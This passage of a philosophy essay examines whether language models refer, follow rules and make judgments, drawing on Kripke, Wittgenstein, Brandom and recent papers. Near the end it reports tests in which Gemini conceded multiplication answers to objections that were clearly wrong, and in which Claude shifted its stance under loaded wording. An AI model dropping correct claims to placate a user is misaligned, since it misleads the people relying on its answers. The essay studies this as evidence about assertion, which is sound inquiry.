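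Izzy and the octopus both learned from text alone, so their training can't be why we react to them differently. A likelier reason is that Izzy wants something and uses words to get it, while the octopus, as Bender and Koller stressed, is not trying to communicate anything. Izzy also has a human brain, which Millikan would think important. The octopus may therefore be a better argument about missing intentions than about missing contact with the world.

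### Does borrowing take an intention?

Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she has broken the chain of uses that leads back to Napoleon. A model that has no such intention might also break the chain, or never join it.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be demanding. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but he refers to Peano anyway. Speakers also don't need to think explicitly about their linguistic community, because small children refer to things without doing so. The remaining candidate is an implicit intention to use a word as others do, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have it.

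Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they don't:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if the right intentions and other attitudes lie behind it.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and attitudes.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about sports equipment, but what she said still seems false. Her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, since any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else.

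Their case for the second premise is weaker. They argue that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the text is about caves or cricket, so nothing inside it could settle which it means. This is true of the vector, or list of numbers, with which the network begins. But later layers change that vector to reflect the surrounding words, and Coelho Mollo and Millière describe training as encouraging such context-sensitive vectors. If a model has just written that bats are the only mammals that truly fly, its internal state makes it more likely to go on to mention wings than wickets. This state is not obviously an intention, but it partly settles which meaning of "bat" is in use, which is what Sita needed an intention to do.

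Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper argument is that people could interpret any set of vectors in endlessly many ways. The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein sequences, and nothing in its numbers shows that they represent words. Nothing in Sita's neurons shows that they represent bats either, but her concept of a bat must get its content from somewhere. Until we know where, we can't rule out that a model has a source of the same kind.

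They also imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English but mean wildly different things. A model trained on that community's text would have the same weights as one trained on ours. They use this against philosophers who think that models respond to whether text is intelligible. It is a weaker objection to the idea of borrowed reference. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people there have the same beliefs about their "water" as we have about ours, but they refer to something else, because they learned the word around a different liquid. If history can make people with the same beliefs refer to different things, it could do the same for two models with the same weights.

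Cappelen and Dever's 2021 theory does not appeal to intentions. In a passage that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text with that name is about a famous boxer, then under this rule a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to the rule as it stands, but the natural repair is to count the sources of the present conversation as well, since the chatbot got the score from the customer's own file.

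### How training selects

Cappelen and Dever's other explanation is about how pretraining adjusts the network's weights. Suppose the training text contains the words "Plato was a pupil of Socrates", and count "Socrates" as one token. If the network gave "Socrates" a probability of *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and about 0.7 for a probability of 50%. The training algorithm then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the penalty, and moves the weight slightly in that direction.

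Training mostly preserves the settings that predict well and gradually removes those that predict badly. Cappelen and Dever compare this to evolution. Natural selection gave hearts the aim of pumping blood, and a designer gave the orange juicer the aim of extracting juice. Neither explanation fits a trained network well, because it has no ancestors and its designers did not choose its billions of weights one by one. Cappelen and Dever think a history of keeping what succeeds and discarding what fails can create aims without ancestors or a designer. They argue that it would be unacceptably human-centred to accept that such a history creates aims in evolution but not in training.

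Training usually adjusts a single network, whereas natural selection acts on many competing animals. But many theories of biological function also allow learning within one lifetime to give something a function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) favours the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, which relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements of theories like Millikan's. If learning can give a brain state a function, it is hard to see why training could never do the same for a network.

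What aim training creates is a separate question. Cappelen and Dever say that it includes truth. Millions of people wrote their sentences in order to say something true, so the training text is mostly true, and so is the output of a network trained on it. But people also repeat myths, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. When a network completes that familiar sentence, pretraining penalizes it less for repeating the myth than for correcting it. Hearts make a thumping sound as they pump blood, but they did not survive because of the sound. The truth of a network's output may likewise be a by-product of pretraining.

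The philosopher Emma Borg makes a similar objection, which Cappelen and Dever quote. She thinks the standard for a model's outputs is plausibility, not truth. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are also biased and often wrong, and we still say they aim at truth. But Borg's objection is about the standard, not the number of mistakes. A weather forecaster who is wrong half the time is still trying to get the weather right, while a novelist who describes every London street correctly may only want her story to be believable.

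### Which stage reaches the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about pretraining. They hold that an internal state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning favoured it for carrying that information. Some cells in the visual cortex, for example, respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

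A language model easily meets the first condition, because people's dealings with the world shaped what they wrote. The second is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can meet it, mainly because post-training often rewards factual accuracy. Suppose it rewards a model for answering that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney. The internal states that help produce the answer then survive because they carry information about Australia, not only because they predict text.

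The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning could make the difference between having content and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate matters, since the states of some very simple animals have content. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they also note that fine-tuning has become much more central to what models can do.

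The critics' better objection is that the rewards usually come from people, who reward the answers they believe. If every rater thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, training would favour "Sydney". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, similarly argues that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters.

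This is persuasive where the reward depends only on someone's opinion, but some rewards depend on what happens. A program that crashes earns no reward for running, even if everyone believed it would run. Coelho Mollo and Millière's post also describes recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what they perceive and do with whether they succeed. Even the octopus could have a history like this if the islanders gave it a crab whenever a catapult built to its instructions worked. The internal states that produced its advice would then persist because of what happened to the coconuts.

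Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. It received lists of moves and no description of the board or the rules. Researchers nevertheless found that its internal activity encoded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When they altered this activity to encode an opponent's piece as the player's own, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. It came to track the board because this was an efficient way to predict the moves.

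Othello has fixed rules and only 64 squares, so this is weaker evidence for subjects like elections or rainstorms. There is some evidence from less tidy subjects. For example, after seeing a few colour words matched with numerical codes, GPT-3 gave good codes for other colour words, which suggests that it had arranged the words roughly as the colours are arranged. Such a match isn't enough for representation, because a pattern can resemble many things without being about any of them. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the match must also play the right role in the system, and that text-based models may well meet this condition.

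Anyone who relies on selection has to accept the strange consequence that two networks with identical weights can differ in whether their states represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but they conclude that its states would represent nothing. An engineer with both files could tell which network's states represented something only by looking up where the files came from. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief further training would begin to give the untrained network's states content, much as Davidson said that Swampman needed only time.

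### Arguing from what a model lacks

Bender and Koller's argument and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's both have the form described in section 1, where judging or meaning requires something a model lacks. Cappelen and Dever call exchanges about such arguments "games of lacks", and *Going Whole Hog* describes three ways to respond.

Critics of a proposed requirement can deny that it is necessary. If someone claims that speakers must share our form of life, for instance, critics can look for people who don't share it but can obviously speak. This test is useful because many proposed requirements turn out to exclude some human beings.

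One could also argue that a model may perceive the world, through the electrical signals that carry text to it. Anyone who argues this would have to specify which causal connections count as perception, because if all of them did, a weathervane would perceive the wind.

Finally, they can turn the argument around. Suppose detectives think that a man shot his neighbour, and his lawyer objects that the killer must have owned a gun and her client doesn't. If the detectives have his signed confession, and the lawyer has only the statistic that most people in the area don't own guns, the detectives should conclude that he probably owns one. If their only evidence is that he owed the neighbour money, and a thorough search has found no gun, they should start to doubt that he did it. In the same way, Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT understands our questions because it answers them, and answering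 a question requires understanding it.

This inference is legitimate when both sides agree that the system has the ability. Everyone could see that Othello-GPT predicted legal moves. Someone who thought this required information about the board had reason to expect the network to contain that information, and researchers found it there.

An argument from ability begs the question when its description of the ability already includes what is in dispute. Both sides agree that ChatGPT produces text that would answer the question if a person had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that ChatGPT has answered anything. They think it only seems to because we read a meaning into its words, as someone might with the ants' trail, and often learn something true by doing so. Anyone who replies that we can simply see ChatGPT answering is assuming that this explanation is wrong. Cappelen and Dever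 would need to show that their own explanation is better, for example because it makes sense of how a model keeps to the same subject through a long exchange and corrects a misunderstanding about it.

### Is content enough for judging?

Even if one of the two explanations succeeds and a model's states or words are about things, it does not follow that the model judges. A fuel gauge that shows half a tank when the tank is empty misrepresents the fuel, but only a driver who trusts it misjudges anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, pointing out that the cells that represent edges don't know anything about edges. They claim only that a model's states can have content, not that the model understands.

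Borrowed reference establishes even less about the model itself. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model refers to anything by using them. Luke's message is about Peano when it appears on his friend's phone, but the phone has no opinions about Peano.

The two explanations can also give different answers about the same output. A model's word "dog" may refer to dogs because English speakers use it that way. But the internal state that produces the word may track something slightly different, such as whatever people tend to describe as a dog. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models have contents that don't match human concepts. If they do, we might understand a model's sentence correctly and still be wrong about what, if anything, the model had judged.

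Even in the least demanding sense, to judge is to take something to be true, and a system can represent something without doing that. A model that writes dialogue for a character who thinks the Earth is flat produces a sentence about the Earth, but that is no reason to say the model thinks the Earth is flat. A coding agent, by contrast, might plan a repair on the assumption that a certain file exists, look for the file, fail to find it and change its plan. Here a representation guides what the agent does, and the agent drops it when the evidence goes against it, which is much closer to taking something to be true. Training may explain how the agent's state came to be about the file, but whether the agent takes the file to exist depends on how it uses that state now.

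## Following a rule and the agreement of a community

A coding agent that looks for a missing file applies the concept of a file to a new case. It can judge truly or falsely only if some ways of applying the concept are correct and others incorrect. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed at length what makes them so. On one influential reading, he concluded that only a community can, so nobody could apply a concept correctly or incorrectly entirely alone. That would be a constitutive social requirement on even the simplest judgments.

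Wittgenstein imagined a teacher who trains a pupil to write out a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way. The teacher meant him to write 1002 after 1000, but had probably never thought about that step, and the examples he gave fit both continuations. As Kant's regress shows, a second rule about how to apply the first would not help. In section 201, Wittgenstein stated the paradox that a rule seems unable to settle what anyone should do, since any action fits it on some interpretation and so none could break it.

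### Plus and quus

Kripke made this into a sharper puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Nora has done thousands of sums, always with numbers below 57, and someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she ought to have answered 5. Perhaps she meant *quus*, which Kripke defined like this:

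*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

| Question | Answer if "+" means plus | Answer if "+" means quus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic asks which fact about Nora makes it true that she meant plus. He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, he isn't questioning her arithmetic or her memory.

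Her past answers can't be that fact, because they would have been the same either way. An instruction in her head can't be that fact either. She may have learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all, but the sceptic will suggest that by "count" she meant *quount*, which matches counting only while the heaps are small.

A more promising answer is that Nora was disposed to say 125. She would have said it if someone had asked her yesterday, whereas a person who meant quus would have said 5. Kripke had three objections. First, Nora's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Everything she would ever say therefore also fits *skaddition*, which matches addition for numbers she can manage and gives 5 for the rest. Second, she could be disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly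 answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6, we want to say that she is adding badly, but if she means whatever function her answers fit, she is computing some other function perfectly. His third and main objection was that a disposition concerns what she *will* say, whereas meaning plus is supposed to settle what she *ought* to say.

In *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), the philosopher Simon Blackburn answers the first two. A brittle glass would break on a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if it could never get there. In the same way, Nora's habits of adding can cover sums she won't live to do. She is also disposed to withdraw some of her answers when she checks them, so we can say that she means the function that fits the answers she would keep, which deals well with ordinary slips. But Blackburn agrees with Kripke that dispositions don't explain what it is to be faithful to a rule.

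Some philosophers would reject an earlier step in the sceptic's argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Crispin Wright's example of a landowner who intends to prosecute all trespassers. His intention covers trespassers he has never thought about, and nobody finds this mysterious. Nora might simply intend to add in the same way. Kripke called the appeal to a basic state of this kind "desperate", though he allowed that it might be irrefutable. If Wright is right, the puzzle is much weaker, and solving it doesn't require a community.

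### What other people are supposed to add

Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about Nora makes it true that she means plus. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that she does, and what use saying so is to them. A grocer reads "five red apples" on a customer's slip and counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. As long as the two agree in dealings like this, each may say that the other means five by "five". If Nora answers 5 to 68 + 57, people will correct her, and if she keeps doing it they will stop trusting her to give change. A person considered alone has no such check. Wittgenstein wrote of someone who keeps a diary of a private sensation that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and he concluded that there is no right or wrong about it.

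All this depends on people finding the same steps natural. When adding 2, nearly everyone writes 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein called the shared background of activities and reactions a form of life, and *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) says the agreement includes how people act, judge and correct one another, as well as their definitions. Kripke thought nothing deeper explains this agreement.

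Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker drew a weaker conclusion from the same passages. They agree that following a rule is a practice, but they think a practice has to be repeated on many occasions, not shared by many people. The encyclopedia article *Private Language Problem* separates the two views. The weaker view is that others must be able to understand a speaker's words in the right circumstances. The much stronger view is that a person who has always lived in isolation could have no language, even if others could understand his sounds.

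### Crusoe and the marked trees

Defoe's Robinson Crusoe grew up in England, so he is a poor test of the stronger thesis. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined a Crusoe who is stranded before he is old enough to speak and later makes up words for the things on his island. Ayer thought this was psychologically unlikely but logically possible.

In an example Blackburn credits to Michael Dummett, an isolated Crusoe finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. He can do it on demand, perhaps with the help of diagrams, so we would naturally say that he follows principles. Norman Lillegard replied that a man who had never met another person would have no reason to regard one arrangement of colours as the solution. This objection is fair for puzzles, whose goals people invent, but weaker where the goal is to stay alive.

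Asaro (1994), in *A Case for Private Language*, gives an example of that kind, though he uses it against Ayer. Crusoe eats a fruit and marks the tree to show whether the fruit was edible or poisonous. Later he returns, takes the mark to mean "edible", eats again and becomes ill. He may have made the wrong mark or misread it on his return. He has only his memory to rely on and nobody to ask, so Asaro concludes that the mark means whatever Crusoe wants it to mean.

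That argument is persuasive if there is only one tree. But suppose Crusoe has marked forty trees, some with a notch and some with a cross, and all the other notched trees have fed him safely. If he now decides that a notch means "poisonous", he will avoid safe fruit and eat poisonous fruit from the trees marked with a cross. He would do much better to conclude that he notched one tree by mistake. Blackburn makes the general point that once someone uses a private classification to make predictions, it is ludicrous for him to think that whatever seems right is right.

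The best reply comes from the philosopher Martin Kusch, in *Normativity and Community*. Blackburn compared a person's successive selves to the members of a community, who can agree or disagree with one another. Kusch answers, following Michael Esfeld, that if today's Crusoe changes the rule to suit himself, no earlier self can argue with him or punish him, whereas Kusch's family can browbeat him until he gives in. Kusch also doubts that a disappointment could teach anyone what a mistake is. A man who reasons from his stomach ache to a wrongly marked tree must already have the idea of correctness, and Kusch thinks people get it from being taught and from having to justify themselves to others. Ants also follow marks to food, and we don't suppose they have any notion of doing it correctly.

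Kusch may well be right about where people get the idea, but this is a causal claim, and Ayer had already granted that his Crusoe was psychologically unlikely. A Crusoe has nobody to argue with him, but he can still fall ill from what he eats. If he somehow did go back to the suspect tree, try a small bite and cut a new mark, he would be treating the old mark as wrong. We have no reason to think the ants ever do this.

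Kripke's verdict on Crusoe was milder than his argument suggests. He allowed that a physically isolated man could follow rules, but added that in saying so "we are taking him into our community". Blackburn finds it hard to see what this adds, since we also use our own standards when we say that there is a tree on the island, and the tree would be there whatever we said. Kusch objects because the main way we tell whether someone is following a rule is to ask him to explain himself, and Crusoe can't.

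Kusch holds that a person can follow a rule only while he belongs to a group whose other members follow the same one. Someone who privately resolves to go running every morning also decides whether a hangover excuses him, so nothing he does can break the rule. In a proposed counterexample from Colin McGinn, everyone else dies while you are asleep. On Kusch's view you would wake up unable to follow the rule for addition, though you could still work out how long your tinned food would last. Kusch thinks such examples only restate the individualist's position, but most people will find it easier to believe that the survivor can still follow the rule.

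### When everyone is wrong

A whole community can be mistaken, as Haugeland's village was about the cows, so correctness is not the same as agreement. Blackburn compares judgment with an orchestra that has no score. If most of the players play notes from a C major chord, one who plays C sharp is wrong only because he clashes with them. But if everyone around Blackburn began to say that 57 + 68 = 5, he would still be right to say 125.

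Kripke can accept this, because he was describing when people may say that someone means plus, not what makes a sum true. The harder problem is that a community is finite too. No nation has ever added numbers too long for any of its citizens to read, so everything its people have done fits a communal version of skaddition. If this kind of fit keeps Nora's past sums from settling whether she means plus, it also keeps the nation's past sums from settling whether its people do.

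Kusch, following Donna Summerfield, answers that a community isn't one large person to whom things seem right. Each member can disagree with the rest, so for each there is a difference between seeming right and being right. That is true, but it doesn't explain how all of them could be wrong together. Suppose a gas leak makes a whole town answer 5 to 57 + 68. The tills stop balancing, people count out coins to see why, and they realize that their answer was wrong by a procedure they themselves accept for checking. Crusoe, with his forty trees, has such a procedure too.

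Other people are still very useful to a rule-follower because they notice errors he misses and hold him to the rule. But they can't give the sceptic any answer that the rule-follower couldn't give alone, so there seems to be better support for the weaker view that following a rule requires a regular practice in which mistakes can be discovered and which others could in principle learn.

### Is a language model inside the practice?

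A language model is almost the reverse of Crusoe, who has a practice but no community. Nearly everything in the model comes from other speakers, because pretraining fitted it to the words of millions of them and human raters then corrected it in post-training.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, treat the training text as the finite history of use in Kripke's argument. They tested addition with models trained on numbers up to a certain length. The models were almost always right within that range, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from earlier research did not remove the collapse, although many extended the range. Barman and colleagues say that this is what the plus and quus problem predicts, and it is good evidence that these networks had not learned a general procedure. But Kripke's sceptic would raise the same doubt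 about a network that never failed, and a wrong answer can be a mistake in adding rather than a correct answer for some other function. Most people would also fail to add two 300-digit numbers in their heads. They could use a calculator, and a model that can run code can similarly use a program to do the sum.

Barman and colleagues also note that in a continuing practice, people correct a speaker who breaks a rule, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". This describes testing well, but when models are in use, people also object to their answers and ask for reasons.

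Post-training might correct a model as a rule-follower, or it might only condition it. Kusch distinguishes following a rule from acting in accordance with it. Signs on London Underground escalators tell people to stand on the right. Many tourists can't read the signs but stand on the right anyway, so they act in accordance with the rule without following it. A model might be like these tourists, because a rating changes its weights whether or not it understands that it was wrong.

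But children start in much the same way. Parents praise a child who says "table" in front of a table and correct her when she says it in front of a chair. John McDowell calls this sort of training "initiation into a custom". So being shaped by training can't by itself put a model outside the practice. What the model can do with the rule afterwards matters more. Unlike the tourists, who can't state their rule, a current model can state the rule for carrying digits, find the step at which a user's sum went wrong and retract its own answer when the user finds a slip. If explaining oneself is the main test, as Kusch says, models do much better at it than Crusoe. A sceptic may call these explanations further conditioned output, but would then need a test that children pass and models fail.

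The 2011 blog post *wittgenstein rule following* considers an automaton that speaks perfect English from the start. It argues that the automaton is obviously not doing what other speakers do, because they learned the language and continue to influence one another's use of it. A language model did, in a sense, learn from other speakers. A user who corrects it can also change how it uses a word for the rest of the conversation, but the correction is usually lost after that.

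Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that any of this amounts to taking part. In an exchange between a person and a model, he argues, only the person enforces correctness, only people answer for the consequences, and the output has no standing until a person takes it up. He draws here on Robert Brandom's account of how speakers keep track of one another's commitments. He also holds that the model does not share our form of life, and recalls Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion that talked. Fenoglio attributes our ability to understand what models write to our practices, not to a background we share with them. More capable models would not change his conclusion, because his criterion is "positional", meaning that it concerns a system's place in a practice, and no behaviour could satisfy it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines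 such a place.

His claim about consequences is largely true at present, but the one about correctness is more doubtful. Suppose a user writes that 68 + 57 = 115, the model objects, and the user checks and accepts the correction. Fenoglio would say that the objection counted only because the user accepted it. On Kripke's account, however, the same is true of Nora. No fact about her in isolation makes her a rule-follower, and her standing depends on how others receive her answers. Fenoglio uses this argument to show that nothing inside a model could give it standing, so he can't also say that Nora has standing because of something inside her. Kripke wrote that a community can call someone a rule-follower if they pass the tests it uses for its own members. Membership may consist only of being accepted on those tests. If so, people who correct a model, ask for its reasons and rely on its sums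 have already begun to accept it as a member.

The tests we apply to people are too broad for a pocket calculator to pass, even though it agrees with us about sums more reliably than any person does. Someone who means five by "five" can also buy five apples, notice that the bag holds only four and complain. A calculator can do none of this, but a model with the right tools can do a good deal of it.

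Full members of a community also help determine what counts as correct. If nearly everyone came to call electric scooters "vehicles", the word would apply to scooters, but if every language model did so and people did not, we would say the models were mistaken. Models are therefore judged by the community's standards without yet having much influence on them, roughly as a small child is. People could come to defer to models about the use of words, but this would not by itself show that models are full members, since people already defer to dictionaries and nobody thinks that dictionaries speak English.

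On the weaker view, acceptance matters much less, and a practice might not need human speakers. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that began with no language and developed a shared code while training on a joint task. The paper argues that their signals meet Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game, because the agents use them regularly and in a coordinated activity, and anyone can check whether a use is correct. Meeting these criteria would be enough for a practice that others could join, but it doesn't show that any agent treats another's odd signal as a mistake, which Kripke's account would require.

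The coding agent has something closer to Crusoe's trees. Suppose it uses two different names for the same file in different parts of a program, and the program crashes. The agent has to find out which name the rest of the program uses and change the other. Deciding that both names were right won't fix the crash, and if it changes the wrong one, the program will crash again.

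## Taking on commitments and being held to them

The coding agent can learn from a crash that one of its file names is wrong. A colleague can also ask why it chose that name, and object if the reason is poor. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom thought that judging belongs to exchanges like the one with the colleague. Sellars argued in 1956 that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing what goes on inside her.

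Brandom built a theory of meaning on this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He compares a person with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. A child may be no more reliable than the parrot, but she can conclude that the thing has a colour, rule out its being green and explain how she knows. Brandom thinks a claim gets its content from what follows from it, what supports it and what it excludes. These relations depend on what else one accepts. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* uses an example from Brandom, in which "it's red" is a reason to think that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry isn't.

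On this view, someone who judges that a berry is ripe takes a position they may have to defend. A parrot never takes such a position, because nothing it squawks commits it to anything else.

### Keeping score

A commitment is what a speaker must answer for when she makes a claim, and an entitlement is her right to make it. People who talk together keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. The score is implicit in which claims they challenge, repeat and rely on.

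Suppose Joan and Ravi are on an island in October and need to get back to the mainland. The table gives Ravi's score for Joan after each move.

| Move | Joan's commitments | Joan's entitlement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joan says that the last ferry leaves at nine. | The last ferry leaves at nine. | She has it by default, so Ravi can plan on her word. |
| Ravi asks how she knows. | No change. | In doubt until she gives a reason. |
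| Joan says that the timetable on the pier gives nine. | The last ferry leaves at nine, and the timetable says so. | Her reason restores it. |
| Ravi points out that the timetable expired in September. | No change. | She loses it for the ferry but keeps it for what the timetable says. |
| Joan takes back what she said about the ferry. | The timetable gives nine. | She is entitled to everything she still claims. |

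Joan loses her entitlement even if the winter timetable happens to match the summer one and the last ferry does leave at nine. By saying that the last ferry leaves at nine, she also committed herself to there being no ferry at ten, whether or not she had thought about it. Brandom distinguishes such consequences from the commitments a speaker acknowledges, and other people often notice the consequences before the speaker does.

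Ravi has a score too, because he must now be ready to say how he knows the timetable expired. A ferry worker who overhears them may score them both differently, since she knows the winter times. Brandom denies that anyone keeps the official score. Each person distinguishes between when Joan thinks the ferry leaves and when it does leave, and any of them may think all the others are wrong. In this way, Brandom tries to keep judgments answerable to things as well as to people.

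### The case against current AI systems

Brandom's account suggests an argument against machine judgment:

1. To judge is to undertake a commitment.
2. Something can undertake commitments only if others recognize it as able to, and only if it can bear the consequences when a commitment fails.
3. Current AI systems have no such recognition and bear no consequences.
4. So current AI systems do not judge.

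This constitutive requirement concerns a judge's present standing more than its past. Fenoglio defends something close to it, as does Sambrotta (2026) in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. The article he discusses argues that language models reproduce the patterns of reasoning without taking part in the practice, so they only simulate assertion. Sambrotta calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody takes on the commitments that assertions carry.

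A party guest who pronounces two friends married says the right words, but does not marry them. He lacks only the authority, which the state could give him. Giving a parrot the same authority would not help, because it would still have no idea what it was doing. Sambrotta thinks that language models lack both the ability and the standing to take on commitments. Each claim needs its own evidence.

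### Judging in silence

The premise that judging is undertaking a commitment is harder to accept when nobody hears the judgment. A detective on a train concludes that the butler is lying and tells no one. Brandom follows Michael Dummett in treating judgment as assertion turned inward, so he would say that she still has a commitment. This is plausible, because if she remembers that the station clock supports the butler's story, she has to give up her conclusion or explain the clock away.

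But she can do that without anyone else's help, much as Haugeland's scientist can hold herself to getting things right. So we can agree that judging involves commitment and still deny that it requires other people. Brandom's defenders could say that the detective learned to question herself by answering other people's questions. She probably did, but that is a claim about what caused her ability, and a different sort of thinker might acquire it another way.

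People can judge without asserting anything, so proving that language models cannot assert would not prove that they cannot judge. Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that they cannot assert. When all goes well, he says, a person who asserts something gives her word, and others learn from her because she cares about getting things right for them. He calls this attitude discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what one's partner wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Respect in a shared activity calls for respect in return, since otherwise one partner would be "mooching" off the other. Almotahari thinks we owe present-day models no such respect, and concludes that they have none for us.

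Some philosophers reply that passengers learn about a gate change from an airport loudspeaker in the same way whether a person or a computer makes the announcement. Almotahari answers that if the computer's announcement works without cooperation, it passes on knowledge in a different way from giving one's word. That seems right about a loudspeaker, which can't find out which flight anyone is taking, but a language model can ask what a user needs and change its answer accordingly. Anyone who counts this as respect can reverse Almotahari's argument and conclude that we do owe the model something, perhaps something as small as an honest account of what we want to know.

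### Children, companies and people who forget

The history of American courts poses a problem for the idea that commitments depend on other people's recognition. Many states once barred Black people from testifying against white people. The courts gave their word no standing, but Black people obviously made judgments. A defender of this idea can say that Black people recognized one another, and that the courts ought to have recognized them too. But if the courts were wrong to refuse, the people they barred already had whatever makes recognition appropriate. Likewise, people's refusal to recognize an AI system doesn't show that it lacks what would make recognition appropriate, and Fenoglio's claim that no behaviour could bear on its standing becomes hard to accept.

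In children, recognition and ability can grow together. When a three-year-old says there is no milk, her father may ask whether she looked behind the juice, but he won't make her pay for the extra bottle he buys. He expects her to give reasons long before he expects her to bear the consequences of a mistake. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, cites a study of children aged 12 to 18 months in which about half of their attempts to communicate led to some kind of repair. Adults treat a noise as an attempt at a word and show the child how to say it, well before she could explain what she was trying to say.

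Some philosophers think chatbots are at a similar halfway stage, which they call proto-assertion. Sambrotta rejects this because he thinks models respond only to statistics about which words go together. His description fits pretraining better than training that rewards a model when a program it wrote runs.

A company can bear consequences without feeling anything, since it can break a contract and pay damages. The damages do some good because directors and shareholders notice the loss and change what the company does. A law could give an AI system a bank account and take damages from it. But if the loss didn't change what the system did next, the account would only be an insurance fund.

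A company's press officer can voice a commitment that isn't hers. When she announces that the firm's bottled water is safe, the firm has to answer for the claim, and she may privately doubt it. An organization's chatbot could be in the same position, except that it might have no private view that could differ from the official one. Sambrotta objects that in most conversations with language models, the model isn't speaking for any identifiable party. This is true when someone chats with a general assistant about ancient Rome, but much less so when a customer uses the chatbot on an airline's website.

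A final example is Ines, who forgets every conversation within minutes. She tells her neighbour that the plumber has been, because the tap has stopped dripping. He shows her that someone has turned off the water, and she takes it back. By evening she remembers none of this, but she still made a judgment. Her neighbour can keep track of what she claimed and took back, since Brandom's scorekeeping doesn't depend on the speaker's own memory.

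*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's view that language systems should not make promises, because they cannot follow through beyond a given interaction. Because Ines forgets, her friends would be unwise to rely on her promise to feed their cat on Friday unless she wrote it down. But she can still judge that the plumber has come.

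### How models respond to a challenge

The three-year-old and Ines can't bear the consequences of their mistakes, but they can give a reason for a claim and drop the claim when the reason fails. If that is enough, the case of AI systems depends on whether they do the same or only produce suitable words.

In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) holds that speakers must care how others assess what they say, and must assess what others say in turn. In mid-2024 he challenged two models' answers to a multiplication of large numbers. Gemini always conceded that he was right, even when he clearly wasn't, and GPT-4o kept offering to recompute. If Joan gave up every claim as soon as anyone frowned, she would not be withdrawing anything in Brandom's sense. A good test must therefore include bad objections, which the model should resist. Piwek's results are out of date,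 but his point still applies to newer models.

Muhammad tried a harder challenge in November 2025. He asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It recommended regulation, partly because such companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". He then asked it to reconsider the question in more loaded terms, such as "commodification of intimacy". Claude took these concerns seriously and called for stricter regulation, but it did not explain why exploitation on this scale should not lead to a ban.

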